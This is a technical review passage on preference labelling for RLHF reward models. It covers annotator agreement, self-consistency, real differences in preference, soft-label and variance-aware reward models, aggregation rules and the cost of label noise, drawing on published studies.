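Even the range from 72% to 83% doesn't show whether the annotators were good. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) model an annotator's chance of choosing the better response as the logistic function of β × gap, where β is the annotator's ability and the gap is the difference in quality between the two responses. A careless annotator with β = 1 judging a pair with a gap of 1.6 is right 83% of the time, as is a careful annotator with β = 4 judging a pair with a gap of 0.4. Agreement would therefore be 72% both for two careless annotators on the easy pair and for two careful annotators on the close pair.

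Sun and colleagues then assume that response quality is normally distributed and calculate the share of correct labels. This share depends only on the product of annotator ability and the spread of quality, so the same accuracy can come from better annotators or from more varied response quality. The first two columns below give their values, and the last gives the agreement that the same assumptions imply for two equally able annotators.

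| β² × variance of the quality gap | Correct labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 59% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 64% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 70% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 78% |

(Sun and colleagues define the variance as that of a single response's quality, but their numbers fit the variance of the gap between two responses, which is twice as large.)

Agreement rises from 64% in the second row to 78% in the last if annotators have 2.2 times the ability, or if the same annotators compare responses whose quality varies 2.2 times as much. A project can therefore raise its agreement rate just by choosing easier pairs, such as a strong model's response and a weak one's. Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts and prove that under fairly general assumptions this increases the expected share of correct labels.

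Published rates often mix the two causes. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement ranging from about 65% for their least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for their most proficient on the easiest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean-speaking annotators scored the same responses from 1 to 5 and gave identical scores 52.2% of the time. They agreed less as the responses got better. If that holds generally, agreement will tend to fall as models improve, even if annotators stay just as careful.

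A low agreement rate can also result from deliberately choosing pairs that are hard to judge. Lv and colleagues screened out weak reports and kept the two best for each question, because they expected the reward model to learn less about fine distinctions from pairs with an obvious winner. Their agreement rate of 71.4% might have been much higher if they had paired good reports with bad ones, but the labels would have been less useful for their purpose.

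### Agreement with researchers and with oneself

Agreement between annotators shows how well one person's label can stand in for another's. Agreement with the researchers shows whether annotators apply the standard the researchers have in mind, and it can be low even when annotators agree with each other. A person's agreement with their own earlier choice shows how stable that choice was. If people often reverse their own choices, some of the disagreement between people must come from the same instability rather than from different tastes.

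*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people's preferences stay the same over time. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which used stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

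Participants changed their minds on about a third of the pairs, even though the questions were their own and nobody was better placed to judge the responses. The difference between strong and slight preferences is less certain, at only about 1.4 times its standard error, but it fits the pattern in OpenAI's summarisation labels, where reward models predicted hesitant choices much less accurately. The researchers later tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which made the labels more reliable but the test easier.

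Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked self-agreement, but across two formats. Their 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, rated responses one at a time and, on a separate occasion, compared the same responses in pairs, with the option of stating no preference. The 720 pairs came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The preferences implied by a person's ratings matched that person's direct comparisons on 60% of pairs, while direct comparisons by two different people matched on 59%. The corresponding kappas were 0.50 and 0.40, so people were somewhat more consistent with themselves than with others, despite the change of format.

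How consistently annotators repeat their ratings also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a lenient criterion, but similarity is probably also easier to judge consistently than preference.

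Some responses, at the other extreme, give people almost nothing to judge. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in PRISM where the same person had scored both. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

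### Training, interfaces and reading habits

Many projects try to raise agreement by having annotators discuss their differences. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on video generation, five professional annotators rated batches of 200 pairs and discussed their disagreements after each batch until agreement stabilised. These discussions can correct misunderstandings of the task, but they can also lead annotators to adopt the same arbitrary rule, and the agreement rate would rise in either case.

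Selecting annotators has a less predictable effect. For InstructGPT, a model that followed written instructions, OpenAI chose annotators with a test of how well they recognised harmful outputs and responded to the preferences of different groups. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these annotators agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, compared with 77.3 ± 1.3% for a separate set of annotators who had not taken the test. These figures give no evidence that the test improved agreement. They don't show that it reduced agreement either, because the two sets of annotators may have judged different pairs.

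Changing the interface can lower agreement, at least at first. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) interviewed six trained annotators who had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries. They then built a new interface that was easier to read and could highlight a word wherever it appeared in the article and summaries. In each interface, three annotators judged the summaries of each of 500 articles. Average kappa fell from 0.59 in the old interface to 0.46 in the new one. If annotators chose the five positions about equally often, raw agreement fell from about 67% to 57%.

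Annotators using the new interface were also asked to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked, so the effect of the design can't be separated from that of the harder task. Practice seemed to help, since kappa was 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. All six annotators, including one who never used the highlighting, said it was useful.

The format of the question may affect agreement less than developers often assume. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a kappa of 0.40 when annotators compared two responses directly and 0.38 when preferences were worked out from separate ratings. Direct comparison brought little benefit, even though it should remove differences in strictness between annotators.

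de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read before choosing. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF so that 300 online participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Three people judged each pair, and alpha was 0.25. People who agreed were more likely to have gone back to something they had already read. People who disagreed were more likely to have moved back and forth between the two responses, and they read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word against 315). Slow reading probably reflects harder pairs, so telling annotators to spend longer wouldn't necessarily raise agreement.

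Participants also tended to skip the ends of responses, especially responses they rejected. De Langis and colleagues found no link between the share of words people read and whether they agreed. If most people skip the same passage, they can agree with each other even if they all missed an error in it.

### Rates published since 2022

InstructGPT's agreement rates are among the higher ones in early work on general assistants. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time on the dialogue data they collected in 2022, as de Langis and colleagues note. Participants in the mouse-tracking study matched the original labels 59% of the time on a sample of the same data.

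In later studies, agreement varies with the subject. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed on 70% of pairs when judging helpfulness and 86% when judging harmlessness. Lv and colleagues' experts had a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people chose the better of two research proposals, and alpha was only 0.24.

| Labels | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
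|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Annotators who labelled training data | 72.6% | ≈ 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | A separate group of annotators | 77.3% | ≈ 0.55 |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2022 | Annotators with researchers | 63% | ≈ 0.26 |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Students with each other | 70% | ≈ 0.40 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Graduate students, ties allowed | 59% | 0.40 |
| de Langis and colleagues | Online participants | ≈ 62% | 0.25 |
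| Lv and colleagues | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | Annotators with each other | – | 0.24 |

(The sign ≈ marks conversions that assume two options, each chosen half the time.)

Annotator agreement shows no sign of a rise between 2022 and 2026. Annotators may not have improved, or they may have improved while the responses became harder to tell apart.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89, far above this range, for more than 40,000 comparisons. They collected three to five labels per pair on a six-point scale and kept the three that agreed most. They then dropped pairs on which those three differed by more than two points, and calculated kappa on the rest. Such selection would produce agreement even among people who hadn't read the responses. For example, five coin flips always include at least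 three with the same result, so keeping the three most similar would give perfect agreement. Selection inflates the reported kappa less than this, because the scale has six points and some pairs had only three labels.

The earlier HelpSteer2 data give an idea of how much filtering can raise agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.878 for its filtered preferences, while *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 for HelpSteer2 labels without this filtering. The lower figure comes from differences between separate ratings, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, removing pairs with large disagreements raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72, with the labels otherwise unchanged.

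### When annotators share a shortcut

The formula for accuracy gives 72% agreement whether annotators are right 83% or 17% of the time. People rarely do worse than guessing overall, but they can on some kinds of pairs if they all rely on the same misleading cue.

Agreement can rise while labels become less accurate. Suppose annotators start at 83% accuracy and 72% agreement, then all adopt a shortcut that leads them to choose the worse response on a fifth of the pairs. They now agree on all of those pairs, and their accuracy and agreement on the rest stay the same. Overall agreement rises to about 78% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72), while accuracy falls to about 66% (0.8 × 0.83).

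Something like this may have happened in the 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues, where annotators seem to have favoured copied sentences. Retesting wouldn't have caught the problem, because someone who always uses the same shortcut gives stable answers. Similarly, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency check, even if the researchers meant something else. They recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups of annotators interpret the criteria differently.

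Attention checks have the same limitation. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses, and annotators gave 46 of 48 the maximum similarity score. This is good evidence that they were paying attention, but attentive annotators can still judge responses by the wrong feature.

Annotators' own explanations are also weak evidence of what influenced their judgments. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), researchers told annotators to judge the substance of a response, then used a language model to classify the reasons the annotators wrote. Only 5.9% of these mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors such as the response agreeing with the user. The researchers took this as a sign that the guidance had worked. But annotators who know they should ignore style have an incentive not to mention it, and they may not notice its influence.

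Testing labels on new annotators exposes a labeling shortcut only if the new annotators don't share it. OpenAI split InstructGPT's annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to other annotators, but all five groups had the same instructions and had passed the same screening, so they could still have shared a shortcut.

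Agreement within a dataset can hide a preference that comparing datasets would reveal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined how often people preferred the response that more strongly validated what the user had said. Labels in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, often favoured that response, while labels in the Community Alignment dataset often went against it. The researchers attribute part of the difference to how the projects collected labels.

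Researchers can check more directly by building pairs in which a suspected shortcut favours the worse response. For example, they can pair a copied summary that misses the point with an original one that captures it. Annotators who rely on the shortcut will then agree on the wrong answer, and the researchers will know it is wrong because they made the pair.

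## When disagreement is a real difference of preference

High agreement can hide a shared mistake. Low agreement can mislead too, because two people who judge carefully may want different things from a response. Developers who try to raise agreement as far as possible rely on an argument with three premises:

1. One response in each pair is better than the other.
2. When annotators disagree, at least one of them has therefore made an error.
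3. Removing errors improves the reward model.

If each pair has a better response, disagreement is error, and removing errors helps, then developers should settle split votes by majority or discard those pairs. The first two assumptions depend on what people want and how firmly they want it, while the third is about training.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examines the individual labels behind two public datasets. Four annotators compared each of MultiPref's 10,000 response pairs and marked their preference as significant or slight, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the paper derives preferences from the differences in scores. It calls a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.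 In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

These rates alone don't show that the annotators had different preferences. If one response were always better and each of four annotators independently picked it 83% of the time, they would still split on 52% of pairs. The researchers read diverging pairs to see what people might have disagreed about, and listed ten possible causes based on 100 pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they assigned causes consistently (kappa was just under 0.6). They could assign several causes to the same pair.

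| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Responses fit different readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
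| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Some annotators may have missed errors in the responses or thought them unimportant. However, errors did not contribute to the disagreement in 86% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 76% in HelpSteer2. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste.

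That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the responses. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so length can look like the cause even when an annotator misread the prompt. Coding unanimous pairs in the same way would show whether these differences are more common where annotators disagree.

### A short answer and a long one

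One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace is better for a gift. One response lists six factors to consider in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the individual's preference. The prompt doesn't mention who the gift is for or how much advice the user wants. Someone standing in a shop may want the short answer, while someone with no idea what to buy may want the list.

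Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer the short answer and 40% firmly prefer the long one. (*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the same split for people who like direct answers and people who like caveats.) Four annotators would be unanimous only 16% of the time, although none of them made an error. Most of a large panel would almost always choose the short answer, so the majority label would be the same as if everyone had preferred it.

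Training on every label instead of the majority gives a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which represents the split correctly. Reinforcement learning can still exaggerate that split. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the best policy under the KL penalty writes the short one 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1, an effect researchers call preference collapse.

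A better response might give a one-sentence answer followed by two or three factors, or ask who the gift is for. The reward model can't learn to prefer such a response from labels on the original pair, however many people supply them. More context in the prompt would also remove some of the disagreement, but it wouldn't when people differ over the style of a poem.

Sometimes both answers are correct. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people can date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts on locally contested subjects. For each prompt, three of them judged the same three responses and could accept any number. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two.

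This figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. People can also accept two responses and still prefer one. The independence example is more convincing, because annotators could take more care and still choose different dates.

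### Choices that are not stable preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues question the assumption that annotators have preferences to disagree about. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion only when asked. They therefore place labels on a spectrum from no preference to a settled one.

Besides PRISM, the researchers applied their 15-point threshold for inconsistent scores to PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a request. They found that 36% of 673 pairs of ratings were inconsistent, though some of the paired requests differed in harmfulness. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls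 and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers also classified 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave different scores to identical responses. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference, often because the response was just a greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to form a preference on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one like a real but unsettled view. These proportions come only from inconsistent ratings, so we can't use them to estimate how common each type is among all labels.

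To compare annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Most annotators averaged below 1. Their ratios formed a continuum rather than separate groups of good and bad annotators, and demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. This suggests developers can't solve the problem by screening out a few unreliable people.

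However, the ratio can penalise careful judgement, because someone who separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme gets a higher ratio than someone who rates them all at 100. This may help explain why annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the high-ratio annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

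### Telling the two apart

A 60/40 split on the necklace pair could arise in two ways. Perhaps 60% of people always choose the short answer and 40% always choose the long one, or perhaps everyone is undecided and chooses the short answer 60% of the time. Two annotators agree 52% of the time in both cases. But a person who judges the pair twice always repeats their choice in the first case, and does so only 52% of the time in the second.

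In one retest, ChatGPT users reversed about a third of their choices after three days. This and the few other available retests suggest that a good deal of disagreement comes from unstable choices.

Unstable choices aren't always errors. Someone who finds the Kanye West reply balanced one day and evasive the next has a reasonable view on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can usefully learn. They want developers to exclude choices that reflect no preference and to fix questions whose wording changes the answer.

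*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that when three annotators split two to one, the third may hold a different standard or may have misread the post. A single round of labels can't show which, but repeating some questions would help. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. If five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 an item, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

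### How reward models score split pairs

A reward model that represented disagreement well would give similar scores to two responses that divide people. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by training Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and on all the individual labels, then evaluating them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. It measured how well a small score difference identified pairs on which people had strong opposing preferences. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of this kind has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

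| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Predicted mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The Bradley-Terry models and two larger public reward models did slightly worse than guessing at finding split pairs. A model that predicted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores also had trouble identifying them. The scores it gave the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed which was better, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others the other.

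Majority labels are the same for a three-to-one vote as for a unanimous one, but training on all the labels didn't help. One likely reason is that a single score has to represent both how good a response is and how much people differ about it. A response that half of people love and half hate can get the same middling score as one that everybody finds mediocre.

### Soft labels and predicted variance

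Instead of a majority vote, developers can train on a soft label, the share c of annotators who preferred response A. If Δ is A's score minus B's, the loss becomes

loss = −c log σ(Δ) − (1 − c) log σ(−Δ)

The loss on a soft label is the average of the ordinary loss over the individual labels, so training on a soft label has the same effect as training on each label separately with equal weight. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people really differ, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one true answer.

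Experiments with soft labels have given mixed results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref with either soft or majority labels. Soft labels gave lower accuracy than majority labels on the RewardBench benchmark (71.7% against 75.9%) but higher accuracy on another, PPE-P (59.3% against 57.1%). In reinforcement learning, the policy trained against the majority-label model soon got worse, as judged by a separate reward model, while the policy trained against the soft-label model avoided this rapid decline. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought predictions closer to annotators' views on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones.

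Fang and colleagues also predict how much opinions of each response vary. Their model gives a response a mean score m and a spread s, and assumes that people's opinions follow a normal distribution:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, about 92% of people should prefer A. If both spreads are 2, only 64% should.

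Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the means and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The means and spreads that the model learned from comparisons alone were also strongly correlated. Fang and colleagues add two "anchor" labels for each response, which record whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response with an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

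Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 73.2% for the same kind of model without anchors. On PPE-P, accuracy with anchors was 58.2%, slightly below that of the plain soft-label model. Since an AI judge supplied the anchors, some of the gain on RewardBench may come from that judge's knowledge rather than from a better account of human disagreement.

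### Preference strength and annotator identity

A vote count doesn't measure how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers each high-income user's benefit by one point and raises each low-income user's by ten. If 80% of users are high-income, mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of users would label the response without it as better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons that record only which response people prefer, even with unlimited data.

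Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response supplies some of the missing information, although people use such scales differently and can exaggerate. The mean-and-variance model in *Diverging Preferences* learned from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences. Its accuracy on MultiPref was 66.4%, compared with 53.3% for an earlier version that learned only from the direction of each choice. The two models also differed in other ways, so the extra labels may not explain the whole improvement.

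Recording who gave each label shows whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. If annotators split 60/40 on each of two pairs, the same 40% may have dissented both times, or the dissenters may have been largely different people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025) point out that infinitely many combinations of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares. Their method doesn't use annotator identities or try to reconstruct the groups behind the votes. Instead, they train a small set of reward functions whose votes match the shares.

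If a dataset records which annotator gave each label, developers can estimate a reward function for each annotator. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this by learning a few shared reward functions and weighting them differently for each annotator. If the annotators' identities are also linked to demographic information, developers can see whom a majority vote overrules. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), most demographic groups considered some material unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe.

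### One policy still needs a decision rule

However much developers record, a policy that receives the necklace question still has to answer it. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use several policies with different preferences. A system can show users a range of answers or combine them, pick the policy that fits a user's stated preference, or choose a policy at random in proportion to its support. Matching each user's preference works well for length and tone, but less well for deciding whether to help with a dangerous request. Halpern and colleagues also warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers.

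A developer who deploys one policy for everyone has to choose whose preference wins when people differ. A developer who pools the labels makes this choice implicitly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare all pairs of responses equally often, Bradley-Terry training with enough data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins.

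This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose the necklace example also includes a 1,000-word answer, and 60% of people rank the answers short, medium, long, while 40% rank them medium, long, short. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The medium answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the long one every time, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score even though most people prefer the short one. The short answer would have won without the 1,000-word answer, so whoever chose to include that answer changed the result. The majority could make the short answer win again by falsely claiming to prefer the long answer to the medium one.

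Reward models that predict variance also need a rule for turning their predictions into a ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The rate was 13% for a model that predicted a distribution of scores, when the researchers ranked responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only a little. Ranking by the lowest scores gives objectors something close to a veto, which makes sense for dangerous requests but could make answers to harmless ones bland.

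AI judges use their own criteria to pick winners, even when annotators disagree. The judge tested in *Diverging Preferences* picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, about as often as when they agreed. When people were divided over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

Whether a dissenting label is an error depends partly on the annotator's job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who provide evidence the designers lack, and those who have authority to decide on behalf of a wider population. OpenAI's summarisation researchers mostly treated annotators as an extension of themselves, so they counted even a sincere choice against an annotator if it departed from the researchers' standard. If annotators instead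 have authority to decide for a wider population, their differences are legitimate votes, and developers need to justify whom they chose and how they combine the votes. Outsiders can rarely check either, because the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

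## What label noise costs and whether to drop disputed pairs

The case for raising agreement also rests on the assumption that removing errors improves the reward model. Some disputed labels reflect real differences in what people want, but others are wrong. A developer can leave the wrong labels in, correct for them during training, or discard the disputed pairs. The choice depends on how much the errors harm the reward model, and random errors do far less harm than errors that follow a pattern.

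### Random flips

Let p be the chance that people would prefer response A on careful reflection. Suppose annotators then reverse a share e of the labels at random, regardless of the pair. The share of labels that favour A becomes

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, most labels will still favour the better response given enough labels, but the majority will be smaller. If 90% of people prefer A and annotators flip 17% of labels, about 76% of labels favour A, and the score difference that best fits them falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

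The random error in an estimated share shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a signal 1 − 2e times as strong takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to detect.

| Labels flipped | Signal left (1 − 2e) | Comparisons needed, relative to no flips | Agreement between two such annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times | 82% |
| 17% | 0.66 | 2.3 times | 72% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 4 times | 62.5% |
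| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 times | 58% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times | 52% |

OpenAI's summarisation annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, their 64,832 comparisons carry about as much information as 28,000 error-free ones. Under the same assumptions, each comparison carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as an error-free one, where e is the error rate. This fraction equals kappa, so a developer can use published agreement to estimate how many comparisons are needed. A kappa of 0.25 means collecting four times as many as with error-free labels.

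Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for direct preference optimization (DPO). In their simplified setting, the number of comparisons that guarantees a given quality of policy is proportional to

κ × d / (1 − 2e)²

Here d is the number of parameters. The factor κ measures coverage by comparing how much responses vary under possible policies with how much they vary in the training data, in the direction where the training data fall furthest short. The effects of noise and poor coverage multiply, so if κ rises from 1 to 4 and annotators flip 17% of labels, the requirement grows about ninefold. The formula is an upper bound for a policy that is linear in fixed features, so the exact numbers don't carry over to large networks.

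### What reward models lose in practice

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept these shares of their highest accuracy:

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena votes | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
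| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that flipping labels barely matters until the rate reaches 30–40%, but this understates the harm in some of these results. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, so if a model's peak accuracy was 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. Keeping 78.9% of that peak would mean an accuracy of about 55%, only five points better than guessing, while keeping 95% would mean 66.5%.

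The loss is small because accuracy rises slowly with more data. With 30% of labels flipped, each comparison is worth only a sixth of an error-free one, so the effect is like cutting the data to a sixth. In OpenAI's summarisation project, accuracy rose by about 1.1 points each time the data doubled. Cutting the data to a sixth undoes about 2.6 doublings, which would lower accuracy by about 3 points. Noise should therefore do more harm on datasets where extra pairs help more. SafeRLHF fits this pattern. Its accuracy gained the most from each doubling, and flips lowered it more than they lowered UltraFeedback's with all four base models.

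Flipping labels also brought the predicted preferences closer to 50%, as the formula implies. Accuracy doesn't measure this change because it counts only which response scored higher. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels improved calibration, cutting the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident. Smaller score differences are harmless if the errors in the scores shrink in proportion, but otherwise a policy that selects for high scores will more often select for errors.

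Label noise reduces accuracy more when the dataset is smaller. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2, which has far fewer pairs than UltraFeedback. The model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary. Since an arbitrary label is right about half the time, this resembles flipping 25% of all the labels. With only arbitrary labels, accuracy was 53.2%.

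Additional label noise hurts the policy more when the noise rate is already high. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train 770-million-parameter models for summarisation and dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people's true preferences, so the researchers knew which labels were wrong. At noise rates below 30%, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the policy's win rate against its starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting model with 45% of labels wrong but lost to it at 50%.

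Gao, Alon and Metzler tested randomly flipped labels and two kinds of error that are more common when responses are close in quality. At the same overall rate, all three kinds of error did similar harm. With enough labels, each kind averages out to the correct preference, so the result doesn't extend to mistakes that annotators share.

### Losses that correct for random flips

Developers who can't buy cleaner labels can change the loss instead. Let L be the ordinary loss on a recorded label and L′ the loss if that label were reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues propose

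corrected loss = [(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the reward model scores the better response one point higher and e, the share of wrong labels, is 0.17. The corrected loss is 0.06 when the label is right and 1.57 when it is wrong. The average, weighted 83% to 17%, is 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss on a correct label. On average, then, training on noisy labels with the corrected loss has the same target scores as training on clean labels with the ordinary loss.

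The correction restores the size of the score differences but not the information lost to the flips, so the developer still needs the extra comparisons. The correction is also risky when each pair has one label. Because the formula subtracts part of L′, the loss falls without limit as the score difference grows in the recorded direction. A large network can keep lowering the loss by memorising individual labels, unless training stops early or limits the scores.

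Label smoothing, an older method, adds the second term instead, giving (1 − e)L + eL′. This makes the model's predictions less confident, unlike the correction, which makes them more confident. For a pair with one label, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model predicts the recorded preference with probability 1 − e, which limits the score difference to about 1.6 at e = 0.17.

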